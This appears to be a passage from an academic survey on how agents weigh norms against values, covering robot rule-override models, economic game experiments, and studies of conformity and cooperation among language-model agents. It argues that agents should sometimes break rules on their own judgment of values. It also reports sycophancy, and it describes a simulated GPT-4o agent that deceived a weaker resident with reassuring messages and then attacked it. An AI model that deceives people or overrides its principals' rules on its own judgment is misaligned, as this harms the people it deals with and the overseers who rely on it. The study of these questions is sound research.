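Weighing a norm against a value allows for degrees. If breaking the rule carries a penalty, as in the earlier comparison of penalties and constraints, the robot stops at a red light when it is delivering a parcel but runs the light when it is delivering blood. With a penalty of 0.3, it also runs the light to deliver a hot meal.

An agent needs a stronger reason to override a norm. Sileno and Zurek define a function, θ, that takes the norms, the agent's values and the current state, and returns extra rules that determine which norm to override in that state. One way to limit overrides is to allow them only if the gain in value, or the harm avoided, exceeds a threshold. Another is to allow them when some value would otherwise fall below an acceptable minimum.

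θ is defined for states where conflicting norms leave no acceptable action, as in the earlier case of the ambulance behind the robot. The robot with the blood still has one acceptable action, stopping. To cover its case, a designer would have to make the robot also check forbidden actions for large gains.

An override with a threshold of 0.6 gives the same choices as a penalty of 0.6. However, a penalty applies to the total, whereas a group can restrict an override to certain values, for example by counting harm to people and ignoring late meals. An override also leaves a record of which norm the agent overrode and in what state. Sileno and Zurek describe a further step that rewrites the rulebook to include these decisions, so the park could have a written exception for emergency medical deliveries.

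### The ant and the grasshopper

An agent that can override a norm needs a way to judge whether a case is exceptional. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that agents should judge this by reasoning about the values that norms serve. They use Aesop's fable in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves. They compare it with the parable of the prodigal son, in which a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance.

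The model is a diagram of states connected by arrows. A state specifies whether each animal is alive, how much food each has, and whether it is summer or winter. Each arrow stands for a joint action, with one action by each animal, because the outcome depends on what both do. Labels on the arrows show which values the joint action promotes or demotes.

| State | Joint action | Result | Effect on values |
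|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, no food stored | Both work | Both have plenty for winter | Both lose pleasure now and can feast later |
| Summer, no food stored | The ant works, the grasshopper plays | Only the ant has food | The grasshopper gains pleasure, the ant loses it |
| Winter, the grasshopper asks for food | The ant refuses | The grasshopper dies, the ant feasts | The grasshopper loses its life, the ant gains pleasure |
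| Winter, the grasshopper asks for food | The ant gives | Both live | The grasshopper keeps its life, the ant gives up its feast |

Each label supplies an argument for or against an action. In summer, the grasshopper has four:

- It should not play, because that puts its life at risk.
- It should work, because that makes a feast possible later.
- It should play, because playing is a pleasure now.
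- It should not work, because work is unpleasant.

Arguments for incompatible actions attack one another, and an attack fails if the agent ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking one. An agent that ranks life above pleasure therefore accepts the first argument, rejects the last two, and chooses to work. It could not have chosen on the basis of pleasure alone, because pleasure supports both working and playing.

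Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, reads two norms into the fable of the ant and the grasshopper: everyone should work, and those who do not should starve. In winter, the second norm requires the ant to refuse the grasshopper food, but the value of the grasshopper's life is a reason to share.

If the only values are life and pleasure, the ant can justify refusing to feed the grasshopper only by ranking its own pleasure in feasting above the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil rule this out with the principle that an agent should not put its own lesser values above more important values of others. But they also consider that refusing may promote justice, because the grasshopper knew it would need food and chose not to work. Simulations give this some support, because norms in them tend to collapse unless agents punish both violators and those who fail to punish violators.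 The father in the parable of the prodigal son puts mercy ahead of justice, but the son has repented and the father is expected to forgive only once. The model has to record past offences to represent this.

A third description, in which the ant enjoyed the grasshopper's singing, reverses the argument from justice. The food is now payment for a service, so justice requires the ant to give it. Suppose the ant had promised to pay, but the harvest then failed and left enough food for only one of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justify either keeping its promise or saving its own life.

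The method makes the ant's reasons easier to inspect than a single total would. However, the ant's decision depends almost entirely on the labels and their order, which the argument scheme does not supply. The scheme therefore cannot show whether refusing is just, though it can show why an ant that puts justice first refuses.

### Whether agents should judge when to break a rule

Bench-Capon and Modgil's case for giving agents this ability has three premises and a conclusion:

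1. Nobody can write rules that foresee every case.
2. In some of the cases they miss, an agent should break the rule.
3. Only reasoning about values can tell the agent which cases these are, and how to break the rule.
4. So agents that act in the open world must be able to reason about values.

For the first premise, they borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles. Suppose the park puts up bollards to keep people safe. If someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards keep out the ambulance and make people less safe.

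The premise is hard to deny, but it also applies to models of value. If an agent's diagram has no state for a heart attack, the agent has no argument for letting the ambulance in. Values still have an advantage once the agent recognises what is happening, because "protect people's lives" already covers the new state, whereas the ban on vehicles needs a new clause. In a closed warehouse where designers can list every state, both problems can be avoided, and Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that fixed rules may be enough there.

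One objection to the second premise is that rules are useful partly because others rely on them, so an agent that breaks one can surprise everybody else even if it has a good reason. Bench-Capon and Modgil's own traffic example illustrates this. A British driver, who has to keep left, finds a stationary obstacle ahead. The driver and an oncoming driver can each continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. In ten of them, the first driver continues or slows down and hits the obstacle. Stopping is safe but makes no progress. Changing lane works if the other driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if the other driver continues or only slows down.

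Changing lane therefore depends on the oncoming driver being less reckless. If both drivers had obstacles on their side and reasoned this way, each might pull out expecting the other to stop. But if the road is empty, the driver can cross into the other lane without endangering anyone, which is better than waiting or driving on the pavement. So the objection shows that breaking a rule does the most harm when someone is relying on it at that moment, not that agents should never break rules.

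Agents also become more predictable if they turn their exceptions into rules. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Bench-Capon and Modgil quote, thought that wise people think hard about a crucial moral question and then condense the answer into a principle for similar cases. For example, drivers already expect one another to pull out around parked cars.

The word "only" makes the third premise too strong. Lawyers often settle conflicts between rules by preferring the more specific rule, the later one or the one from a higher authority, and a robot could also ask a person. But these legal principles require a second rule, and a person may not answer in time.

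A more serious problem is that agents make mistakes. Suppose a robot meets 100,000 red lights and going is justified at 100 of them. If it judges 99 percent of cases correctly, it will go at 99 of the 100 where it should, but also at 999 of the 99,900 where it should stop. That is about ten unjustified violations for every justified one. This could still do more good than harm if the justified violations save lives and most of the others happen at empty crossings, but not if the errors are concentrated at busy crossings, where judging is harder. Requiring a large estimated gain before the robot overrides the norm helps, because a small error in the estimate is then less likely to change the decision.

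An agent can also make exceptions to a norm that happen to suit it. The ant's refusal has the same result whether the ant cites pleasure or justice, and Bench-Capon introduces justice because the ant's preference otherwise seems selfish. The principle about one's own lesser values rules out the refusal if the ant cites pleasure, but not if it cites justice.

Bench-Capon and Modgil would give agents a ranking of values that their society accepts, taken from court decisions and from stories with a moral. They do not propose learning the ranking statistically from many cases, because that method finds common rules and the agent needs help with exceptions. However, the two stories they use recommend opposite choices. They accept that several rankings may fit a society's decisions, and that some variety among agents may be useful. That is reasonable for a society, but an agent with a selfish motive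 may then have more than one acceptable ranking to choose from.

### Explaining a violation

Sanctions discourage justified violations of a norm as well as unjustified ones. Whoever imposes a sanction can waive it, but only if they agree that the violation was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the authorities did not agree that Gandhi's and Mandela's violations were justified. An agent that breaks a norm for a good reason therefore needs to convince others that the reason is good.

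*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates agents that explain themselves in terms of values. In the paper's example, Bella goes without a mask at the office because the infection risk is low and because masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, as Bella does, so Bella mentions only the low risk and keeps her skin condition private.

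The simulation has 200 agents who move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half value only freedom, meaning acting on their own preference about masks, and half value only health. Each agent decides whether to wear a mask by adding up payoffs from its values, from what is expected in that place, and from other agents' reactions. Suppose an agent who values freedom and dislikes masks is in the hospital. Its values give a payoff of 1 for going without a mask and −1 for wearing one, while the hospital's norm gives −0.5 for going without and 0.5 for wearing one. If values and norms count equally, the totals are 0.5 for going without and −0.5 for wearing a mask, so the agent breaks the norm unless other agents' disapproval is strong enough to make wearing a mask the better option.

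The agent then gives an explanation. The observer adds the stated facts to its own beliefs, works out what it would do in the same situation, and accepts the explanation if that matches what the agent did. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies, running each simulation ten times for 30,000 steps. Agents revealed everything about their situation in the first society and gave the rules behind their decisions in the second. In the third, they gave their rules but left out private facts unrelated to either agent's values.

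| Measure | Reveal everything | Give rules | Give rules fitted to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that observers accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept | 0 | Almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The third society did best on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.12 and 0.10. Tzeng and colleagues describe the effects as large, but that is relative to the small variation between runs. Acceptance rose by only two percentage points, and observers still rejected two in five explanations. The gain in privacy is clearer, but some gain was almost certain because only the third society's agents were built to withhold private facts.

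Agents in the third society became more willing to give up their own goals when others rejected their explanations, so some of the higher payoff probably came from giving way rather than from better explanations. Some new norms also emerged only in that society. Tzeng and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 percent of agents followed it. One such norm was to wear a mask in the hospital when meeting a colleague who values freedom.

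The agents can also recognise one another's values, and observers believe whatever they are told about the facts. Bella could tell Alice that the risk was low when it was high, and Alice could not find out. Explanations can limit self-serving exceptions only if observers can check whether the explanations are true.

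## Telling from behaviour whether a norm or a value is at work

An observer who can't check an agent's explanation has to judge from its behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits both a norm and a value. A robot that follows a rule and a robot that acts on a value both stop at a busy red light, so more footage of busy crossings would not show which is which.

Social scientists have the same difficulty with the ultimatum game, first studied in 1982. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40 percent of the sum.

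Someone who turns down 200 out of 1,000 may value fairness, and dislike the unequal split more than the loss of 200. Or they may be applying a norm that proposers should offer about half and responders should reject offers far below that. Generous offers are even harder to interpret, because a proposer who offers half may also fear that the responder will reject anything lower.

### Four kinds of simulated player

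Mercuur and colleagues turned these explanations into programs and compared them with 5,950 demands and replies that people made in five earlier studies. In a typical study, 16 proposers and 16 responders met a new partner each round and never switched roles. The sum to divide was 1,000.

The value agent cares about wealth and fairness. If it receives an amount r, it satisfies these values to the following degrees:

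wealth = r/1000

fairness = 1 − |500 − r|/500

Wealth rises steadily from 0 to 1, while fairness is highest at an equal split. The agent's weights for the two values, w₁ for wealth and w₂ for fairness, always add up to 2. Its overall score for receiving r is

u(r) = −w₁/(wealth + 0.5) − w₂/(fairness + 0.5)

The constant 0.5 is the one used in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020). Because satisfaction is in the denominator, neglecting either value lowers the score sharply.

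Suppose a proposer splitting 1,000 gives money and fairness a weight of 1 each. Demanding 500 scores −1/1 − 1/1.5 = −1.667, and demanding 600 scores −1/1.1 − 1/1.3 = −1.678. The best demand is 525, which scores −1.665, so the agent offers 475. As a responder, the same agent treats a rejection as perfectly fair but worth no money, which scores −1/0.5 − 1/1.5 = −2.667. It therefore rejects offers below about 174.

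The norm agent has no preference about wealth or fairness and tries to work out what others expect of it. A responder averages the demands it has seen and rejects any demand above that average. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand that responders have rejected and the highest they have accepted. If those are 600 and 500, it demands 550. An agent that has seen nothing yet acts at random.

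The third kind of player, a payoff learner, responds only to its own earnings. It keeps a score for each of eleven possible demands, chooses each with probability proportional to its score, and adds what it earns to the score of the demand it chose. In the version that came closest to human play, the scores start at about 1.4 each, so a single successful demand of 600 raises the chance of making that demand from 9 to 98 percent.

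The fourth model is a mixed group of value agents and norm agents.

### The simulated players against people

Mercuur and colleagues let the agents practise until their behaviour settled, then compared them with people playing their first round. They assumed that people had already learned how to play such games from everyday life.

| Players | Average demand | Spread of demands (standard deviation) | Share of offers accepted |
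|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 0.81 |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 0.82 |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 0.50 |
| Payoff learners | 551 | 259 | 0.60 |

The value agents match people almost exactly, but this is partly because Mercuur and colleagues fitted them to the data. They tried about 80,000 combinations of the average and spread of the agents' weights and kept the closest match. A good fit is not very surprising when there are two adjustable numbers and only two averages to match.

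The formulas also imply that about 65 percent of the agents in the best-fitting population demand exactly 500, because any agent that weights fairness at least an eighth more than wealth does so. An observer could not tell these agents from ones that followed a norm of splitting equally.

The only thing that could be adjusted in the norm agents was how they behaved before they had seen any norm. Some starting points led to human-like demands, but the acceptance rate always settled at about 0.5 or 1. In mixed groups, demands stayed realistic when up to half of the agents were norm agents, but acceptance rates stayed realistic only when very few were. The learners made realistic demands only because responders rejected 40 percent of them, about twice as many as people do.

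Over ten rounds, people's demands rise slightly, while their acceptance rate dips and then recovers. Mercuur and colleagues tested whether the models would change in the same way, starting them from people's first-round behaviour. Value agents cannot change, because nothing in their program depends on earlier rounds. Norm proposers' demands closely matched the human rise. But acceptance by norm responders fell to about half in the second round, because each had adopted the first demand it saw as its limit, and about half of the new demands were higher. The learners' average demand and acceptance rate both differed from people's, although some of the fluctuations were similar.

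No mixture of norm and value agents reproduced all the human results. With about ten norm agents among the 32, most of the averages fell within the uncertainty range of the human averages, but acceptance did not recover in the later rounds. Proposers' behaviour matched the human data best when most agents followed norms, and responders' behaviour matched best when most followed values. Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that people propose from norms and respond from values, because demands and replies affect each other and the two best fits came from different runs.

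### Whether values anchor and norms drift

Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values are a static component that anchors behaviour, while norms are a dynamic one that can move it towards or away from what people do. Much of this follows from how they programmed the agents. A value agent has no memory and cannot change its weights, whereas a norm agent infers the norm from what it has observed, so new observations can shift it. Different programs could reverse the conclusion. A value agent would drift if it gave wealth more weight after each rejection, and a norm agent with the fixed rule "offer half" would never change.

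Assuming that values stay the same over ten rounds is reasonable, since surveys find that people's values are fairly stable. The assumption about norms is more doubtful, because the Dutch drivers who kept to 120 after the speed limit rose were following a norm that did not change with the law.

However, the programs did not specify what demands the norm agents would settle on. Each agent tried to do what others expected, but their demands were more scattered than people's because each had met different partners. With enough value agents to learn from, the norm agents made realistic demands. The simulations therefore support a narrower claim, that agents who learn a norm only from one another may settle on behaviour unlike people's, and that agents with fixed values can prevent this.

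### Estimating one agent's motives

Mercuur and colleagues compared whole groups. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues asked whether an observer could work out the motives of a single proposer who uses both values and norms. The proposer's demand is

d = w × V + (1 − w) × N

where V is the demand its values favour, N is the demand it thinks others expect, and w is the weight it gives its values.

Suppose it demands 600 when N is 550. Many profiles fit, including these three:

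| Weight on values | Demand its values favour | Demand if the norm is 550 | Demand if the norm is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 650 | 600 | 575 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 600 | 560 |

The first agent ignores the norm completely, while the third mostly follows it. Repeated demands of 600 under the same norm would not distinguish them, but a single round under a different norm would. Even then, if an agent gives its values no weight, its demands cannot show what those values are.

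The observer in the study tried more than 19,000 possible profiles for an agent, each combining a preference for wealth over fairness with the weight the agent gave its values. When the observer had seen only a few rounds, an average of 69 profiles fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. Seeing more rounds helped, but the observer still found a unique profile in only about 60 percent of cases.

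Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the observer interact with the proposer. After ten rounds of watching, 57 percent of the profiles were unique. In one method, the observer acted as responder and chose replies to widen the range of norms the proposer experienced. This raised the figure to 87 percent after about eight more rounds. In the other, the observer asked what the proposer would have demanded next if an earlier reply had been different, which raised the figure to 84 percent with about two questions. When the observer could set the norm directly to any level, 97 percent of profiles were unique.

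These results come from an unusually easy case, because the observer knew the proposer's exact formula and the proposer never made mistakes. With people, an observer would also have to guess the formula. The formula used here fits people only roughly, since by round ten the simulated agents demanded 647 on average, while people demanded 584.

### Interventions that separate the motives

An observer can learn more by changing the situation than by watching longer, but has to choose a change that agents with different motives would respond to differently. The table gives predictions for agents that each have only one reason to keep a rule and could gain a little by breaking it.

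| What changes | Fear of sanctions | Others' expectations | An internalised norm | A value that the rule serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see or punish a breach | Breaks the rule | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Others no longer follow the rule or care about it, but fines remain | Keeps it | Breaks the rule | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Breaking the rule no longer harms anything the agent values | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks the rule |

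Only the last change separates an internalised norm from a value. The empty crossing on Sunday was a test of this kind, because the rule still applied but the danger it guarded against was gone.

One way to tell a norm from a value is to remove observers and sanctions and see whether behaviour changes. Gächter and colleagues repeated their red-light task with 103 students in a laboratory, where the experimenters knew who they were. In the laboratory 60 percent waited, compared with 58 percent in the comparable online version, where participants were anonymous. Being identifiable seems to have made little difference to whether people followed this rule. Being watched may matter more in the ultimatum game. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a research review, cites a meta-analysis in which responders were more likely to reject unfair offers if they expected others to watch them. Researchers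 can apply the same test to language models by comparing their votes in named and secret ballots.

Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, had 62 people respond to 180 offers, each a share of 20 euros. Before every five offers, they tried to change participants' expectations with a chart of what a group of proposers had supposedly offered in the past. The charts differed in the average and spread of the offers. Someone who only weighs money against equality should treat an offer of 5 euros the same way whichever chart they have just seen.

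Half of the participants clearly changed their decisions in response to the charts, and people generally accepted more when they expected low offers. Another 39 percent could not be distinguished from people who simply dislike inequality, and 11 percent accepted everything. The 39 percent may include people with a fixed norm about what to accept, because the charts would not affect them either. The half who responded to the charts were not necessarily following a norm, since an offer can also disappoint someone who had hoped for more. The charts showed what proposers did, not what anyone thought they ought to do. An experimenter has to make those two expectations conflict to separate them, as Bicchieri and Xiao did in dictator games.

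Another approach is to change who or what makes the offer. According to *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, adults normally accept a low offer produced by a coin, dice or other random device, but almost half reject an offer of 20 percent or less from a person. A norm about how people should treat one another can explain this difference, since a random device cannot violate it, but a dislike of unequal outcomes cannot, since both offers lead to the same split.

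One test is to change the outcome while keeping the rule the same. Gächter and colleagues did this by putting a donation to the Red Cross at risk. Compliance rose only slightly, so concern for the charity had some effect, but most of those who complied would probably have done so anyway.

### Measuring a norm separately from conduct

If researchers infer a norm from what people do, they cannot then use it to explain why people do it. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* avoids this circularity by having one group of people rate possible actions and another group choose among them. Raters judge how socially appropriate each action is, on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", and earn money if their rating for a randomly chosen action matches the most common one in their session. This rewards them for reporting what they think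 the group's shared judgement is, rather than their own opinion.

Krupka and Weber used two versions of the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the split. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator may give any amount. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final splits.

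The ratings of 199 people, converted to a scale from −1 to 1, were lower when reaching an unequal split meant taking money:

| Final split (dictator, other person) | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more dictators would split equally in the bully version. They also predicted that the rest would more often take everything, because keeping slightly less was now rated almost as inappropriate. Another 106 people then played as dictators. Nine gave away more than half. Of the others, 17 percent split equally in the standard version and 37 percent in the bully version. Among those who kept more than half, 40 percent left the other person nothing in the standard version and 52 percent did so in the bully version.

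To estimate how much people cared about the norm, they assumed that the attraction of an action is

u = β × money + γ × appropriateness

and found the weights that best fitted the choices, β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from the lowest possible rating to the highest adds 2γ to an action's attraction, which is worth 2γ/β, or $5.66. The average dictator would therefore give up about that much to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. With data from an earlier experiment that also used $10, the estimate was $5.68, but with data from one that used $5 it was only $2.67. The price people will pay to comply thus seems to depend on the stakes.

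The raters seem to have agreed on a norm rather than on what most dictators would do, since nearly all of them rated an equal split "very appropriate" or "somewhat appropriate" in the standard version, but few dictators chose it. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and bystanders gave similar ratings, so the method does not just record the raters' interests. *The coordinating power of social norms* (2021) used more than 3,000 participants to test whether other obvious ways to match answers would distort the ratings. It found the method robust, especially where people had clear expectations about proper conduct.

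Dictators who cared only about the final amounts would have chosen the same way in both versions, so the experiment rules out values that concern only the split. But some dictators may value respect for other people's property, which taking $2 violates and keeping $2 does not. A second comparison, which Krupka and Weber take from Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), is harder to explain by such a value. Some dictators could leave with the $10 before the game began, and the other person would never learn that there had been a game. This option cut average giving by about half. Giving the other person nothing was rated −0.07 if the dictator left and −0.80 if the dictator played.

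Estimates of people's values can be wrong if they don't account for norms. *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (2022) found that leaving norms out leads to overestimates of how much people care about helping those who are worse off. With norms included, most participants looked less like moderate altruists and more like either strong altruists or norm followers.

### Measuring a person's respect for rules

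Krupka and Weber estimated how much norms matter on average. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured this for each person, using the task on which the later red-light experiments were modelled. Participants walk a stick figure past five red lights, each of which turns green five seconds after the figure arrives. They start with 8 euros and lose 0.08 euros per second, so they end up with about 6 euros if they never wait and about 4 if they always do. As in the later experiments, the only reason to wait is that the instructions state the rule. Gächter and colleagues count 62.5 percent of participants as having followed it.

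The participants then played games with other people. If people share money only because they care about others' payoffs, how long they waited at the lights should not predict how much they share. If they share because a norm requires it, those who waited longer should share more.

In the dictator game, rule-followers gave more than rule-breakers. In the ultimatum game, they demanded better offers as responders but did not make better offers as proposers. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the proposers' behaviour by the threat of rejection, which gives even a selfish proposer a reason to offer a fair amount. The dictator game removes that threat, so the difference between rule-followers and rule-breakers shows in how much they give.

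They also had groups of four play a public goods game, which works like the joint project in Fehr and Gächter's experiment but without punishment. Contributions help the group, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. Without telling the players, the experimenters grouped them by how long they had waited at the lights, from longest to shortest. Over ten rounds, the groups of rule-followers kept cooperating, while cooperation among the rule-breakers quickly declined.

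In randomly mixed groups, by contrast, waiting time did not predict how much a person contributed. If the task had measured generosity, people who waited longer should have contributed more in any group. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so rule-followers stop contributing when others in their group don't contribute.

The task seems to measure something stable. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, found that people in five countries made similar choices in the simpler task with the blue and yellow buckets. But we can't tell from a long wait at the lights why someone respects rules. One person may have internalised "do what the instructions say" without ever approving of it, while another may value conformity and weigh it against money. An experimenter could try to tell them apart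 by gradually raising the cost of waiting. The person who values conformity should stop waiting at some point, but so might the other if the internalised norm has limited strength.

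## Norms and values in groups of language-model agents

Experimenters can write a language-model agent's motives directly into its prompt, whereas they can only infer a person's motives, such as why someone waits at a red light. This makes such agents convenient for experiments on norms and values, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because the behavior of an agent that follows its prompt may show little about what it would do without those instructions.

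### What a model has at stake

Researchers have to infer a language model's values from its behaviour. Anagnou and Salge use the broader idea of a stake. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. Language models have no bodies to keep alive, so all their stakes are "as-if" stakes, meaning the model acts as though something mattered to it.

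Some stakes, such as the points in the naming game, come from the prompt. These context-level stakes last only while the prompt is in the model's context. Others, which Anagnou and Salge call emulated stakes, come from training and persist from one conversation to the next. A model first learns to predict a large amount of human writing and picks up tendencies that people show in it. Developers then fine-tune it, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and afterwards it acts as though pleasing its user mattered. This is one cause of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

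Many real instructions combine the two. A firm might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" while the agent also tries to help the supplier's agent, and nobody assigns a score to either aim. Because the prompt doesn't specify what matters, the model's training largely determines it.

An emulated stake is the closest thing a model has to a value, because it applies across many situations. A context-level stake is more like a goal. But an emulated stake can resemble a craving, which motivates people without being a standard they judge things by. A tendency to agree with the majority, for example, might be like a value or like a craving.

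### Conformity and its motives

In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often gave a plainly wrong answer because everyone before them had given it. They tested four small models with seven to nine billion parameters. For factual questions, they kept only the ones a model answered correctly on its own. They then asked them again in a dialogue where up to nine other "participants" had all given the same wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to it.

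All the models conformed to some extent, and more so as the majority grew. When the other participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, the model being tested did not do much worse, so unanimity mattered and not just the dialogue. Models conformed more on questions where they had been less confident. For Llama 3, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78 across 57 subjects. These models are now old, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found that frontier models conform too. They asked the same question many times and compared the distribution of answers with and without an invented consensus.

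Zhu and colleagues' prompts did not reward agreement. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced conformity, sharply in two of the four, and Anagnou and Salge infer that the tendency to conform comes from the earlier training on human text. They don't count this conformity as a norm because the other participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model.

The experiment also can't show why the agents conform. People who are unsure of an answer may copy others because they think the others are probably right, which psychologists call informational conformity, or they may copy others to be accepted, which is called normative conformity.

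In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated these motives with a question that has no correct answer. The model plays one of 20 people at a meeting who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gives it a private preference for, say, the apple, and tells it that the colleagues it asked prefer the banana. The conditions differ in one sentence, which tells the model either that everyone will see how each person voted or that the ballot is secret. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times on each of six models.

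Four models sided with their colleagues more often in the named ballot. GPT-5.1 hardly changed, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Models also generally conformed more when the colleagues were regular teammates rather than people they would never work with again. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to none of these changes. The other five models also conformed more when told that their colleagues had seen the room and noted its lighting, but Llama did not.

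Anagnou and Salge conclude that the models' stake in agreeing is at least partly social. The evidence supports this, with two reservations. The preference for the apple came from the prompt, so the models gave up an assigned preference rather than one of their own. The prompt also describes the performance review as a consequence, and a model may be continuing a familiar story about office life the way people usually tell it. But such a model would also conform when it works alongside other agents, which may be what matters for predicting a group's behaviour.

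### Experiments that supply the motive

Anagnou and Salge's main objection to research on norms among language models is that, in most experiments, researchers give the agents the motive they then observe. In the naming game, for instance, formal models already predict that the payoffs will produce conventions. Anagnou and Salge make the same objection to a donor game by Vallinder and Hughes, in which twelve agents repeatedly decide how many units to give one another. The prompt tells each agent to finish with as many units as possible, and only the more successful half pass to the next generation.

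Laboratory experiments on people also specify payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models would act on.

The objection is strongest against the claim that agents developed a norm by themselves, and weaker when different models behave differently with the same prompt. In the donor game, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running on GPT-4o. The payoffs were identical, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

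A better test lets the model decide how much each option is worth. Laurito and colleagues, whom Anagnou and Salge cite, asked models to choose between products, papers and films described by either a person or a language model. With no payoff involved, the models chose the items with machine-written descriptions more often than human raters did. Anagnou and Salge propose running such tests alongside matched versions with explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could then put the same models in real groups, where agents can reward and punish one another.

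### Changing the values of a whole community

Giving agents a motive is less of a problem if the aim is to learn how the motive affects a group. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who work in three factories, send messages, and can give away resources or attack each other. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day to survive, and the factories together can produce at most 25 units a day, which is barely enough for everyone.

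The team used prompts to strengthen or weaken each of Schwartz's ten values in turn. They measured the effect by the population's average size over time, relative to its starting size.

| Change in the residents' values | What happened to the population |
|---|---|
| Less benevolence, or less security | It quickly collapsed |
| More power, or more stimulation | It stayed low |
| Less tradition | It briefly boomed, then settled |
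| More or less conformity | Almost nothing |

The community usually had a stable size and a lower tipping point, below which it tended to die out. With unchanged values, the gap between the two was about 19 residents. When residents valued benevolence less, the gap was about 5, so a few deaths could start a collapse. Valuing power less also narrowed the gap, to about 11, even though valuing it more had lowered the population. The effect of changing a value also depended on how many residents had the changed value. Outcomes changed abruptly when about a quarter of residents valued benevolence less, or when about three quarters valued power more.

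Zhang and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5, to look for types of behaviour in the logs. Communities with more power had more betrayal and deception. In one run without benevolence, an agent picked out a weaker resident and sent it reassuring messages before attacking. But communities with more benevolence had more sycophancy.

Zhang and colleagues gave the agents values through prompts. They acknowledge that a prompt may change several values at once, and that prompting cannot show how a model would behave if it had learned those values in training. They also chose a harsh environment, where helping others matters more for survival. Conformity may have made no difference only because this environment lacked rules.

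Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, included a norm as well as values. Their agents fish in a shared lake and starve if they catch too little. They can pay to punish others, and at the end of each round they propose and vote on a rule for the group. If R is the stock left after fishing and K is the most fish the lake can hold, the stock in the next round is

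R + rR(1 − R/K)

where r is the growth rate, 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. If K were 100, the group could then take 5 fish a round in the harsh environment and 15 in the rich one without shrinking the stock. The agents did not know this formula and had to learn from their catches and from how others fared.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with altruistic, selfish and mixed groups, ten times each, for up to 50 rounds. Each agent started with a short statement of belief, such as the altruistic "Preserve the lake for future generations" or the selfish "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. They report a group size of ten for their simulations with simple rule-based agents.

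In the harsh environment, groups of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lasted longer when they were altruistic, while groups of smaller models failed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruists sometimes caught so little that they starved. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival there, and the mix of beliefs explained only 2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30 rounds.

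Gupta and colleagues then tested three models with parts of the design removed. Groups in which agents could neither learn from others' success nor vote on a rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups with learning alone lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with voting alone lasted 27.1. The overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for groups with both. An explicit norm therefore helped more than imitation on average, but not for every model. GPT-4o groups with voting alone lasted only 16.7 rounds.

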